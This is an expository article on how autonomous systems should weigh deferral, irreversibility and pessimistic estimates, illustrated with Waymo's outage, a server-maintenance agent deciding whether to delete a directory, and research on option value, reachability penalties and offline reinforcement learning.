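According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the outage. Waymo said the outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests", and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. It did not state how many cars had to wait or for how long. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported, so some cars may have been unable to reach anyone.

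An analysis by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some stalled taxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote helpers handle each car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

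A rule that defers in unfamiliar situations is prone to spikes in questions, because the same event can make the world unfamiliar to every copy of a system at once. This risk doesn't show up in average demand. Suppose 100 maintenance agents each ask one question in an eight-hour day, and an administrator needs three minutes to answer each one. The answers take five hours in total, so one administrator is enough if the questions are spread across the day. But if a software update creates the same unfamiliar directory on all 100 servers at nine in the morning, the last agent gets its answer at two in the afternoon. If the disks fill up in two hours, 60 of the servers run out of space before their agents get an answer.

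The administrator could answer once for all 100 agents, but one mistaken approval would then destroy 100 live directories. Waymo faces a similar trade-off in giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively". The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Reducing the requests shortens queues but gives people fewer chances to catch an error that all the cars share.

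### Asking when reviewers are busy

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out when a language model should consult experts who have a queue. The model's answer to each question either goes out at once or waits for an expert, who is always right. If the answer is right with probability h and a wrong answer loses c, the system should ask when

c(1 − h) > M,

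where M is the full cost of one more question: the expert's time plus the extra delay it causes for everything behind it. M grows with the queue, so the system asks less often when the experts are busy.

In the main experiments, the system lost 1 point for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. An expert finished a question in 35% of rounds. By the final-round formula with these values, the system should ask about any answer with h below 0.69 if the queue is empty, but only those below 0.09 if seven questions are waiting. The queue holds eight questions, and once it is full, the system gives the model's answer however doubtful it is.

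At first h is unknown, and the system can estimate it only from the experts' replies. If a few lucky results make the estimate too high for a certain kind of answer, the system stops asking about such answers and never corrects the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore make it use a cautiously low estimate of h until it has enough replies. This mattered most on medical exam questions, where one model was right only 79% of the time even when it gave the same answer in all 20 attempts. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had at least 20 times the regret of their best method.

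Sending out a doubtful answer when the queue is full would be a terrible policy for irreversible actions, and the maintenance agent does not need it, because it can leave the directory alone. Let k be the full cost of asking a perfect reviewer, including the delay. Asking is then the best option when p is between

k/10 and 1 − k/990.

With k = 1, the range is 0.10 to 0.999, as before. With k = 5, it shrinks to 0.5–0.995. At k = 9.9, both limits reach 0.99 and the range disappears, which leaves the original rule of deleting above 0.99 and otherwise doing nothing. No queue is long enough to justify deleting a directory with p below 0.99.

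Developers can break this rule without intending to. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe deferral systems that can pass at most a fixed share of cases to people. Once such a system reaches that limit, it has to decide the remaining cases itself. A time limit has the same effect if the agent treats silence as consent. In both situations the agent should keep the directory.

The result also assumes that leaving the directory alone scores 0. If the disk fills up during the wait and the nightly jobs fail, at a loss of 30 points, the threshold for deleting without asking can fall to 0.96, as in the earlier calculation. A long queue then makes a risky deletion look worthwhile. Reserving spare disk space would keep the fallback harmless for longer and give the administrator time to answer.

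## Why irreversibility is a reason to wait

Sometimes the agent can learn about the unrecognised directory without asking anyone. If a program uses the directory, tomorrow's access log will show it. By waiting, the agent can check the log before deciding whether to delete the directory. Deleting it today would remove that choice, because the deletion cannot be undone. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

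### The argument premise by premise

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made the argument about wild land that a government could preserve or develop. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the model with its assumptions in the open. For the directory, they are:

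- The agent does not know whether deleting the directory will turn out better than keeping it.
- Deleting is irreversible, while keeping leaves both options open.
- The agent will learn more before it has to decide again.
- It will learn this whether or not it deletes the directory today.

Let D be the payoff if the directory ends up deleted, and K the payoff if it stays. An agent that keeps the directory and learns nothing can later choose only the option with the better average, which is worth max(E[D], E[K]). If it learns the truth first, it can choose the better option in each case, which is worth E[max(D, K)] and never less. Deleting today is worth E[D] with or without the news, because the agent can no longer respond to it. The prospect of learning therefore adds value only to keeping the directory. Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the amount it adds:

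OV = E[max(D, K)] − max(E[D], E[K]).

At p = 0.995, deleting the directory has an expected value of 5 and keeping it for good has a value of 0. An agent that learns the truth before acting gains 10 in 99.5% of cases and loses nothing in the rest, for an expected value of 9.95. The option value is therefore 4.95, which equals the expected loss from a mistaken deletion (0.005 × 990). If waiting a day loses 1 point because the disk stays full, waiting is worth 8.95, so the agent should wait even though it is risk-neutral.

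The option value in this example is the smaller of 10p and 990(1 − p), the measure of uncertainty Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed. Waiting to learn the truth is therefore worth most when p is close to the deletion threshold of 0.99.

Fisher and Hanemann's example is a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of western Mexico and might help breeders produce a perennial crop. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit and a 90% chance that developing the land would. The expected future benefits were $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. The option value was still $0.33 billion, so developing the land now was justified only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

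In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes two senses of "option value" in the literature. The sense that comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the value of learning if one preserves, while the sense common in finance is the net value of preserving once learning is taken into account. In the directory example, the first is 4.95 and the second is 3.95 (8.95 minus 5).

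Information is rarely perfect, and a little can be worthless even when more of the same would be useful. Suppose a week of collecting logs reduces the payoff by 1 point through delay and, if the directory is in use, has a 90% chance of showing it. At p = 0.995, waiting a week and deleting if the log is empty is still worth about 8.5 points. At p = 0.5, an empty log would raise p only to 0.91, so the agent would keep the directory whatever the log showed, and the week would be wasted. If each week gives an independent chance of detection, three empty weeks would raise p to 0.999. Waiting that long is worth about 1.5 points after subtracting 3 for the delay.

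*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if no new information is coming. An agent that will know no more tomorrow should delete now at p = 0.995 and collect 5 points instead of 4.

People seem to follow this logic, at least roughly. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996) report strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more later take a less irreversible position today.

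### What makes a loss irreversible

Suppose that a mistaken deletion does harm slowly, at 10 points a day for 99 days. The total is 990, as before. If the agent can restore the directory when it discovers the mistake after one day, it loses only 10. Deleting now is then worth

0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 10 = 9.9,

which is more than the 8.95 from waiting. The possible loss of 990 was equally large in both cases. But when the agent can undo the deletion, news that arrives tomorrow prevents most of the harm even if the agent acts today.

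An irreversible loss is thus one that later information cannot reduce. Let r be the total loss from a mistaken deletion after the agent has done whatever it can to correct it. Waiting for certainty at a cost k beats deleting now when

(1 − p)r > k.

| Loss that remains after correction (r) | Delete now at p = 0.995 | Wait a day for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 8.95 |
| 200 | 8.95 | 8.95 |
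| 990 | 5 | 8.95 |

By this test, a deletion can be irreversible even if the files can be restored. In the first example of caution, the web shop's search index could be fully restored, but the shop lost a day's business worth 990 points in the meantime. Nothing learned later can recover that business, so checking first has the same advantage as it does when files are permanently lost.

At the other extreme, if an action can be undone immediately and without loss, there is no reason to delay it. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* argues that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a business investment that is fully reversible.

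An overconfident agent undervalues waiting. If it assigns a probability of 0.9999 that a directory is obsolete when only 97% of such directories are, it calculates the option value of waiting as 0.1 points instead of 9.7 and deletes the directory immediately.

### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

The fourth premise, that news arrives whatever the agent does, fails when the agent can learn only by taking the irreversible action. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the effect can then disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as the example. Suppose that 1,000 servers hold copies of the same directory, and that the copies are either all obsolete (with probability 0.9) or all in use. If deleting one copy is the only way to find out, the agent should delete one. This risks 990 points, but if the copy proves obsolete,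 the agent can safely delete the other 999. The plan is worth 8,901 points on average. This assumes that the company can survive the loss of one copy.

Another limit concerns choices of degree. For an all-or-nothing choice like deletion, Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed that better future information never makes the irreversible option more attractive. He then asked what happens when the decision-maker chooses an amount x today, such as how much farmland to leave unpaved. Let J(x, b) be the best expected value from then on, given x and the later beliefs b. What matters is how the value of one more unit of x, the derivative ∂J/∂x, depends on b:

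- if it is convex in b, better information raises the best x
- if it is concave, better information lowers the best x
- if it is neither, the effect can go either way.

A function is convex if spreading out its input raises its average. The value of an extra unpaved acre is convex in the planner's later beliefs, because the acre is valuable if the news favours farming and cannot be worth less than zero in the second period, when the planner can still pave it. Better information spreads out those beliefs and so raises the acre's average value. The planner therefore leaves more land unpaved when better information is on the way.

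With savings, however, the prospect of better information can lead a person to save either more or less. If she will soon learn which investments do well, she has a reason to save more now, because spending is irreversible. But that knowledge will also make her better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the outcome depends on her relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly she dislikes proportional swings in consumption. Better information increases saving if this number is below 1, reduces it if it is above 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

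*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had thought. It holds whenever information is worth more to someone with more flexibility, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a harder case, in which harm builds up. Society consumes a substance that may be toxic, and the damage depends on total consumption over two periods. They asked whether a society that expects scientific progress should consume less today than one that expects none. If v is the function that turns later consumption into wellbeing, its risk aversion A and its "prudence" P are

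A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″.

Prudence measures how strongly someone saves in response to future risk. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better information justifies consuming less now only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion. This condition is also sufficient for small risks, risks with two possible outcomes, and a common family of utility functions. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must be no higher than 1 to meet the condition. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

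Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution in this model. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of better information cut today's consumption from 10 units to 4. When society could not remove the substance later, consumption fell below 2 units. But with relative risk aversion of 2, the other effects worked against irreversibility by encouraging consumption, so consumption could rise or fall overall.

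The case for keeping the directory at p = 0.995 still holds, because that is an all-or-nothing choice by a risk-neutral agent. The results do matter for an agent deciding how much of a disk's spare capacity to use tonight, or how often to run a clean-up tool that may gradually wear out the hardware. They also concern only the extra caution that comes from expecting to learn more, and a tool may be harmful enough to avoid even if nobody ever will.

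### When inaction is irreversible too

Waiting can also close off options. If the disk fills up overnight, the order database may crash and permanently lose that night's orders. OECD makes the same objection about climate policy, where both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, and warming that occurs during the delay may be permanent. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad in which precaution is the step that is hard to reverse, because a society cannot instantly undo the pollution controls it has built.

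The usual reply is to count the permanent losses on both sides. Suppose the disk has a probability q of filling up during the wait and destroying orders worth 500 points. Waiting is then worth 8.95 − 500q, which is better than deleting now only if q is below about 0.8%. No general principle favours inaction here. If q is 5%, the agent should delete the directory at p = 0.995 unless it finds a better alternative.

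An agent can often find an action that keeps both options open. If the agent can rent extra storage for the night for 3 points, it avoids both permanent losses, and waiting is worth 5.95. Looking for such an action is more useful than arguing about which default is safer, although a fallback that seems harmless can also do damage, as happened in the Cruise accident.

Option value may also matter less than estimating the basic payoffs correctly. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. In that study, option value justified more conservation, but it made much less difference than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

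### Requiring a path back

To apply any of this, a system has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed that a robot should explore only where it can probably get back to its starting state s₀. Someone may recall the robot at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. Its exploration plan is safe at level δ if a return policy exists such that

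P(the robot gets back to s₀ from S_T) ≥ δ,

where the probability takes into account the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings.

The robot needs a single policy for getting back that works across the possibilities it considers likely. Suppose the maintenance agent knows that one of two commands restores a deleted directory and the other wipes the backup, but not which. A way back certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing it. Planning with an average map of the surroundings can hide such problems.

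Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They tested it in a simulation of a rover on a real stretch of Martian terrain, two kilometres by one. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could drive into a crater and never get out. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

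| Required chance of getting back | Fall in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so some caution made exploration more productive. The best result still came from a plan that accepted up to a 30% risk of never returning, and that level of risk would be far too high for deleting customer records.

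An agent that can return to its starting state may still cause harm along the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) found in another Mars simulation that a rover needed both a way to return and a separate check that each step was safe. Similarly, an agent that publishes private files can restore the server by taking them down, but strangers may already have copied the files.

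### Penalising lost options

The return requirement also treats all irreversible actions alike, so after deleting one directory the agent has no further reason to spare the others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the number of options lost. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 (impossible) to 1. If s is the current state, s′ is a comparison state and 𝒮 is the set of all states, the penalty is

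d = (1/|𝒮|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in 𝒮. The agent maximises its reward minus β times d, and the developer chooses β. A large enough reward can therefore still justify an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

A server with two directories, each present or deleted, has four possible states. With both present, the agent can reach all four. After it permanently deletes one directory, it can reach two, so d = 0.5. After it permanently deletes both, it can reach only one, so d = 0.75. If the agent can restore the directories and the time this takes does not count, d = 0.

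Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds designed to expose bad incentives and found that the choice of comparison state mattered as much as the formula.

| Comparison state | What went wrong | Equivalent on a server |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt, so a customer could not eat it | Restoring files that a colleague deleted on purpose |
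| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back to break | Saving a directory from a scheduled purge as instructed, then deleting it |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | Neither problem occurred | |

In a further test, the agent could reach its goal by pushing a box into a corner, from which it could never move the box again, or by taking a slightly longer route. A simpler penalty for losing the way back to the comparison state failed every time, because both routes received the maximum penalty. The new penalty led the agent to take the longer route. So did a related measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which replaces reachable states with a set of possible goals and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them:

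d = (1/|𝓡|) Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|,

where 𝓡 is a set of reward functions r and V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could earn from state s if r were its goal.

These tests were a proof of concept. The method compares every pair of states, which is impossible on a real server. It also counts states equally, so losing the payroll records adds no more to d than losing an empty folder. In the experiments, the agent counted a state as reachable only after it had observed a way to reach it. In an unfamiliar place, it would have observed few reachable states to lose, so the penalty would start out small just when caution is most useful.

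The earlier objection also applies to comparing with inaction. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A self-driving car that measures its side effects against doing nothing would therefore get no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would also have spilled it.

### Learning what can be undone

Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a system could learn reversibility from the order of events. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes their method as training a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. If a maintenance agent's records often show directories disappearing but almost never reappearing, the agent can infer, without labeled examples, that deletion is hard to undo.

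The estimate of reversibility reflects the systems that produced the records. An agent trained on servers with nightly backups might often see deleted directories restored and conclude that deletion is reversible. It would then judge the same command just as safe on a server without backups, where the deletion could be permanent.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for two other reasons. The method judges reversibility within a fixed period, so it can miss longer routes back to an earlier state, and it uses a single cut-off for all situations, which developers have to retune for each environment. The paper proposes a replacement that keeps a running estimate of reversibility over an adjustable number of steps and lowers the value of actions that seem hard to undo. It also adds an explicit rollback operation, so the system can reverse a bad step as well as try to avoid it.

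### Rollback as a design choice

Developers can also change the server so that more actions are reversible. If the system takes a snapshot before every deletion, and a mistake then loses 10 points in total, the threshold for deleting falls from 0.99 to 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. At p = 0.995, taking a snapshot and deleting immediately is better than waiting a day for certainty if the snapshot reduces the score by less than 0.95 points.

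Rollback is especially useful in unfamiliar situations, where the agent's p may be meaningless. A developer can test in advance whether the system restores files correctly, including files in formats that nobody recognises. The decision then depends less on the agent's understanding of the directory and more on a mechanism that people can inspect.

The restore mechanism has to work, because the agent will rely on it. If restoring fails one time in ten, the average loss from a mistaken deletion is 108 points, and the right threshold is about 0.92. An agent that still uses 0.5 would delete at p = 0.6 and lose about 37 points on average, or 390 if restoring never works. Snapshots should therefore be out of the agent's reach, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

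Someone also has to notice the mistake while the snapshot still exists. If the system discards snapshots after 30 days, a deleted cache is recoverable because the programs that use it fail within hours, but annual tax records may be gone for ten months before an accountant looks for them. The system should keep the snapshot of a directory that nobody recognises for longer than the longest plausible gap between uses, which means more than a year for yearly records.

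## Choosing actions by a pessimistic estimate

When the agent has no log to check, nobody to ask and no snapshot to restore, it has to decide about the directory from what it already believes. Expected value averages over everything that might be true, so many likely small gains can outweigh an unlikely disaster. Pessimistic rules instead rank each action by a low estimate of its value. They differ in how low the estimate is and in what the agent must know to calculate it.

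### Four scores for one deletion

Suppose the agent considers three models of the unrecognised directory. Leaving it alone scores 0 under all of them.

| Model | Weight | Payoff from deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete | 0.90 | +10 |
| In use but recoverable | 0.07 | −10 |
| In use and unrecoverable | 0.03 | −990 |

The expected value of deleting is 9 − 0.7 − 29.7 = −21.4.

The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case,

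max over a of min over m in M of V(a, m),

where M is the set of models and V(a, m) is the value of action a if model m is true. Deleting scores −990 and leaving the directory alone scores 0. The weights play no part.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which a person judges each option by its lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions. A "model" can therefore be a probability distribution over outcomes instead of one definite outcome. In the original two-outcome example, suppose the agent finds any p from 0.97 to 0.999 plausible. The expected value of deleting then lies between −20 and +9, and the agent judges deletion by the −20. If it could narrow the range to 0.992–0.999, the lowest value would be +2 and it would delete.

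A set of plausible models suits an agent that has no sound basis for weighting them. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) presents the argument that a set represents ignorance better than a distribution, because a distribution requires assumptions about more than which models are plausible.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average payoff in the worst share α of cases:

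CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q_u du, for u from 0 to α,

where q_u is the u-quantile of the payoff. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% consists of the whole 3% for the unrecoverable case and 2 percentage points of the recoverable one, so deleting scores

(0.03 × −990 + 0.02 × −10)/0.05 = −598.

CVaR equals the expected value at α = 1 and the worst case once α is 0.03 or less. With only two outcomes, using CVaR is equivalent to raising the threshold on p. The agent should delete if p is above 1 − αB/(B + C). At α = 0.05, this threshold is 0.9995, compared with 0.99 for a risk-neutral agent.

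A lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average:

LCB(a) = μ(a) − λσ(a),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' estimates and λ sets the degree of caution. In practice the models are usually an ensemble of neural networks with equal weights. With the weights above, σ is about 170, so deleting scores −192 at λ = 1.

All four scores tell the agent to leave this directory alone. They disagree when the weights change.

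| Score for deleting | Weights 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | Weights 0.93, 0.065, 0.005 | Weights 0.90, 0.10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −21.4 | +3.7 | +8 |
| Lower confidence bound, λ = 1 | −192 | −67 | +2 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −598 | −108 | −10 |
| Worst case | −990 | −990 | −10 |

With the middle set of weights, only the expected-value rule selects deletion, despite a 0.5% chance of permanent loss. In the last column every mistake is recoverable, but maximin and CVaR still rule out a deletion that gains 8 points on average and can lose at most 10. When inaction always scores 0, maximin rules out any action that could score below 0.

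The lower confidence bound has a different fault. It can penalize an action for unusually good predicted outcomes, because these also raise the standard deviation. Suppose deleting the directory gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and 1,000 with probability 0.1. The mean is 109 and σ is 297, so at λ = 1 deleting scores −188. The agent would leave the directory alone even though every model predicts a gain from deleting it.

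### Why uncertainty alone does not produce caution

A system that represents its own uncertainty can still take the dangerous action. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She forgets that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function gives lava no sensible value.

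Their remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants instead of its definition. Let φ(ξ) count the features of a path ξ, such as squares of grass, and let w be the weights on those features, so that the path's reward is w·φ(ξ). The robot's belief about the true weights is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w),

where w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, M̃ is the training environment, φ̃ is the average feature count her weights produce there, and P(w) is the robot's initial belief. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other reward functions would have done in training. No training path crosses lava, so every possible weight on lava fits the evidence equally well.

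The robot is now uncertain about lava, but uncertainty alone does not make it avoid lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, −5, 0, +5 and +10 for a lava square, and a detour loses 1 point. The average reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through it. In general, maximising expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as maximising their average, which ignores how much they differ. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −10 for lava with −1 for the detour and takes the detour.

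Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of weights from the robot's belief and had the robot choose the path whose lowest reward under any of those weights was highest. They compared it with a robot that took Alice's reward literally, on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The pessimistic robot avoided lava much more reliably, even when it saw only 50 raw measurements per square and no "lava" label. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was then likely to meet a lava square that the classifier had mistaken for the target. The pessimistic robot had a harder inference problem, because it had to both match behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and work out how uncertain the rewards were.

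Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, because one reward function in the sample can penalize lava while another penalizes a different hazard. A single worst case for the path requires one reward function that penalizes all the hazards.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In the three-model example, the agent could also score everything relative to deletion. Deleting then scores 0 under every model, while leaving the directory alone scores −10, +10 or +990. This doesn't change the differences between the actions or the choice by expected value. But the worst case for leaving the directory alone is now −10, so the agent deletes it under maximin. Among the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average behaviour in training worked best. Using the starting state makes a robot tend to stay put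 when it is very unsure, which would suit the maintenance agent as long as doing nothing is harmless.

As with other pessimistic methods, the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it would avoid lava. The method also works only if the robot's initial beliefs include something close to the true reward function. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) adapts the idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. It builds the aversion to uncertain terrain into a single reward function during training, so the robot has less to compute while driving.

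### Learning to be cautious

Developers often tell a system which action is safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system can learn this from ordinary training. They define caution as aversion to risk that comes from unfamiliarity rather than chance.

In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten are labels, which earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh always earns 0.25 and represents asking for help, although the agent isn't told this. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters and gets no further rewards to learn from.

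The method has these steps:

1. Train 2,000 networks to predict the reward for each action, each from a different random start.
2. Begin with a random policy for the new images, draw N of the networks, and score the policy under each one.
3. Average the rewards predicted by the k networks that give the lowest scores.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that would have earned more under that average.
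5. Repeat with new draws, 100 times in all.

This is called k-of-N. If k equals N, the agent plans for the average. If k is 1 and N is large, it plans for nearly the worst case. As N grows with k/N fixed, the score approaches CVaR at the level k/N. With N = 20 and k = 1, the score is still somewhat milder than CVaR at the 5% level. In the three-model example, the worst of 20 random draws averages about −455, compared with −598 for the worst 5%, because there is a 54% chance that none of the draws is the unrecoverable case.

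The method finds the safe action because the networks predict similar rewards for it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that training tends to produce small weights, so for an action with a constant reward, each network learns to output that constant whatever the image. The networks' predictions differ for labelling a boot as "7", so a pessimistic policy chooses the safe action, with its certain reward of 0.25.

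The main baseline was an ordinary network that took the action with the highest predicted reward. The table shows how often each policy asked for help with unfamiliar images.

| Policy | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, all images scored together | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, each image scored separately | 89% | 68% |

When the agent scores all the images together, its most pessimistic network is the one that predicts the lowest total, but that network may still be optimistic about a particular boot. The maintenance agent should therefore apply pessimism to each directory separately. On familiar digits, all the policies were right at least 96.9% of the time, and even the most cautious policy rarely asked for help. The letters that the most cautious policy labelled without asking mostly resembled digits, such as "o" and "s".

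In the next task, no action was safe for every image. Choosing label *a*, from 0 to 9, earned (*a* + 1) if right and lost (*a* + 2)/9 if wrong. A random guess has an average reward of −0.1 whatever the label, but a wrong "9" loses 1.22 and a wrong "0" only 0.22. The pessimistic policies chose lower labels for clothing. An outlier detector would be little use here, because it could flag an image of clothing but there is no fallback action.

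Another task added a help action that earned 0.05 when a signal showed that help was available and lost 1.22 otherwise. The pessimistic policies asked for help much more often than the others when it was available, and never when it was unavailable. Caution also reduced their accuracy on familiar digits. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues scored images separately and help was available, the 1-of-20 policy labelled 84% of digits correctly and asked for help with 10%, while the average-case policy labelled 99% correctly.

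With only 1% of the training images and slightly noisy rewards, pessimism did not make the agent more cautious. The agent had not seen enough to learn that asking for help always earns about the same reward. With 10% of the images, pessimism did make it more cautious, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. An agent with little experience may therefore be less cautious than one with more. When the reward for asking for help was 0.1, the cautious agents asked less often, and when it was 0.5, they asked about almost every unfamiliar image.

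The last task was a small driving simulation. A car earned 1 point per space forward, lost 2 for each space off the road, and lost points equal to twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the average-case policy drove at nearly full speed, while the pessimistic policies drove more slowly and had fewer and gentler collisions. Some of the networks had generalised from crashes beside the road to crashes on it, and the pessimistic policies took those networks' predictions into account.

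These results show that a pessimistic agent can learn caution from ordinary experience, without a safety rule for each task. But the method assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and is unsure only of the rewards. A maintenance agent is often unsure what a command will do. The implementation also evaluates every policy exactly, which is feasible only in small problems.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

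Pessimism is standard practice in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from past records and cannot try anything new. An agent that can experiment usually does the opposite and adds a bonus to uncertain actions so that it will try them, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If it overestimates an action, it soon finds out by trying it. An offline agent cannot correct its errors this way, so they remain when it is deployed.

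The errors also do not cancel out, because the agent looks for the highest estimate. Suppose the server's records cover three clean-up methods.

| Method | Past uses | Average gain | Margin of error | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 14 | −5 |

Choosing by average gain selects C because of two lucky runs. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a neural network can assign a high value even to an action that never appears in the data, and nothing in the data corrects that estimate.

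Choosing by the low estimate selects A, and a short proof limits what this can lose. Let Q̂(a) be the estimated value of an action, Q(a) its true value and Γ(a) a margin large enough that the two differ by at most Γ(a) for every action. The agent picks the action â with the highest Q̂ − Γ. If a* is the best action, then

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ Q̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin for the best action. If B is really the best method, the loss is at most 4 points, however poorly the records cover C.

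For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues subtract a margin from the estimated value at every step. The loss is then at most

2 Σ E[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where the sum runs over the steps h and the average is over the states and actions the best policy would go through. They also proved that in a common simplified type of problem no method can do much better with the same data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the practical gain: the records need to cover one good policy well, instead of every policy the agent might consider.

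The guarantee holds only if the margins are wide enough and the records come from the environment where the agent will work. The second condition fails when the maintenance agent moves to an unfamiliar server. Method A has a narrow margin after ten thousand successful uses elsewhere, even if the new server stores its only backups where A deletes files.

Pessimism can also help during training. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) improved several offline methods by using a lower confidence bound to select the actions from which a system learns.

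### When pessimism is too conservative

An agent that avoids whatever its records do not cover will also miss good actions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two slot machines. The records contain only machine 0, which pays out half the time. The models in an ensemble trained on these records disagree roughly ten times as much on machine 1 as on machine 0. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent plays machine 0 forever, even if machine 1 always pays out.

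Their alternative maximises the average over plausible models, E[J(π, m)], instead of the minimum, where J(π, m) is what policy π earns if model m is true. Since a policy's actions can depend on earlier results, the agent tries machine 1 a few times and keeps playing it only if it pays well. This agent earns slightly less than the pessimistic one if machine 1 is worse, and much more if machine 1 is better.

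On 33 standard datasets, Ni and colleagues found that a full version of this method roughly matched the leading pessimistic methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. In the more realistic tasks, it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or of medium quality with moderately broad coverage. In these cases, a method that stays close to the recorded behaviour will repeat mediocre decisions.

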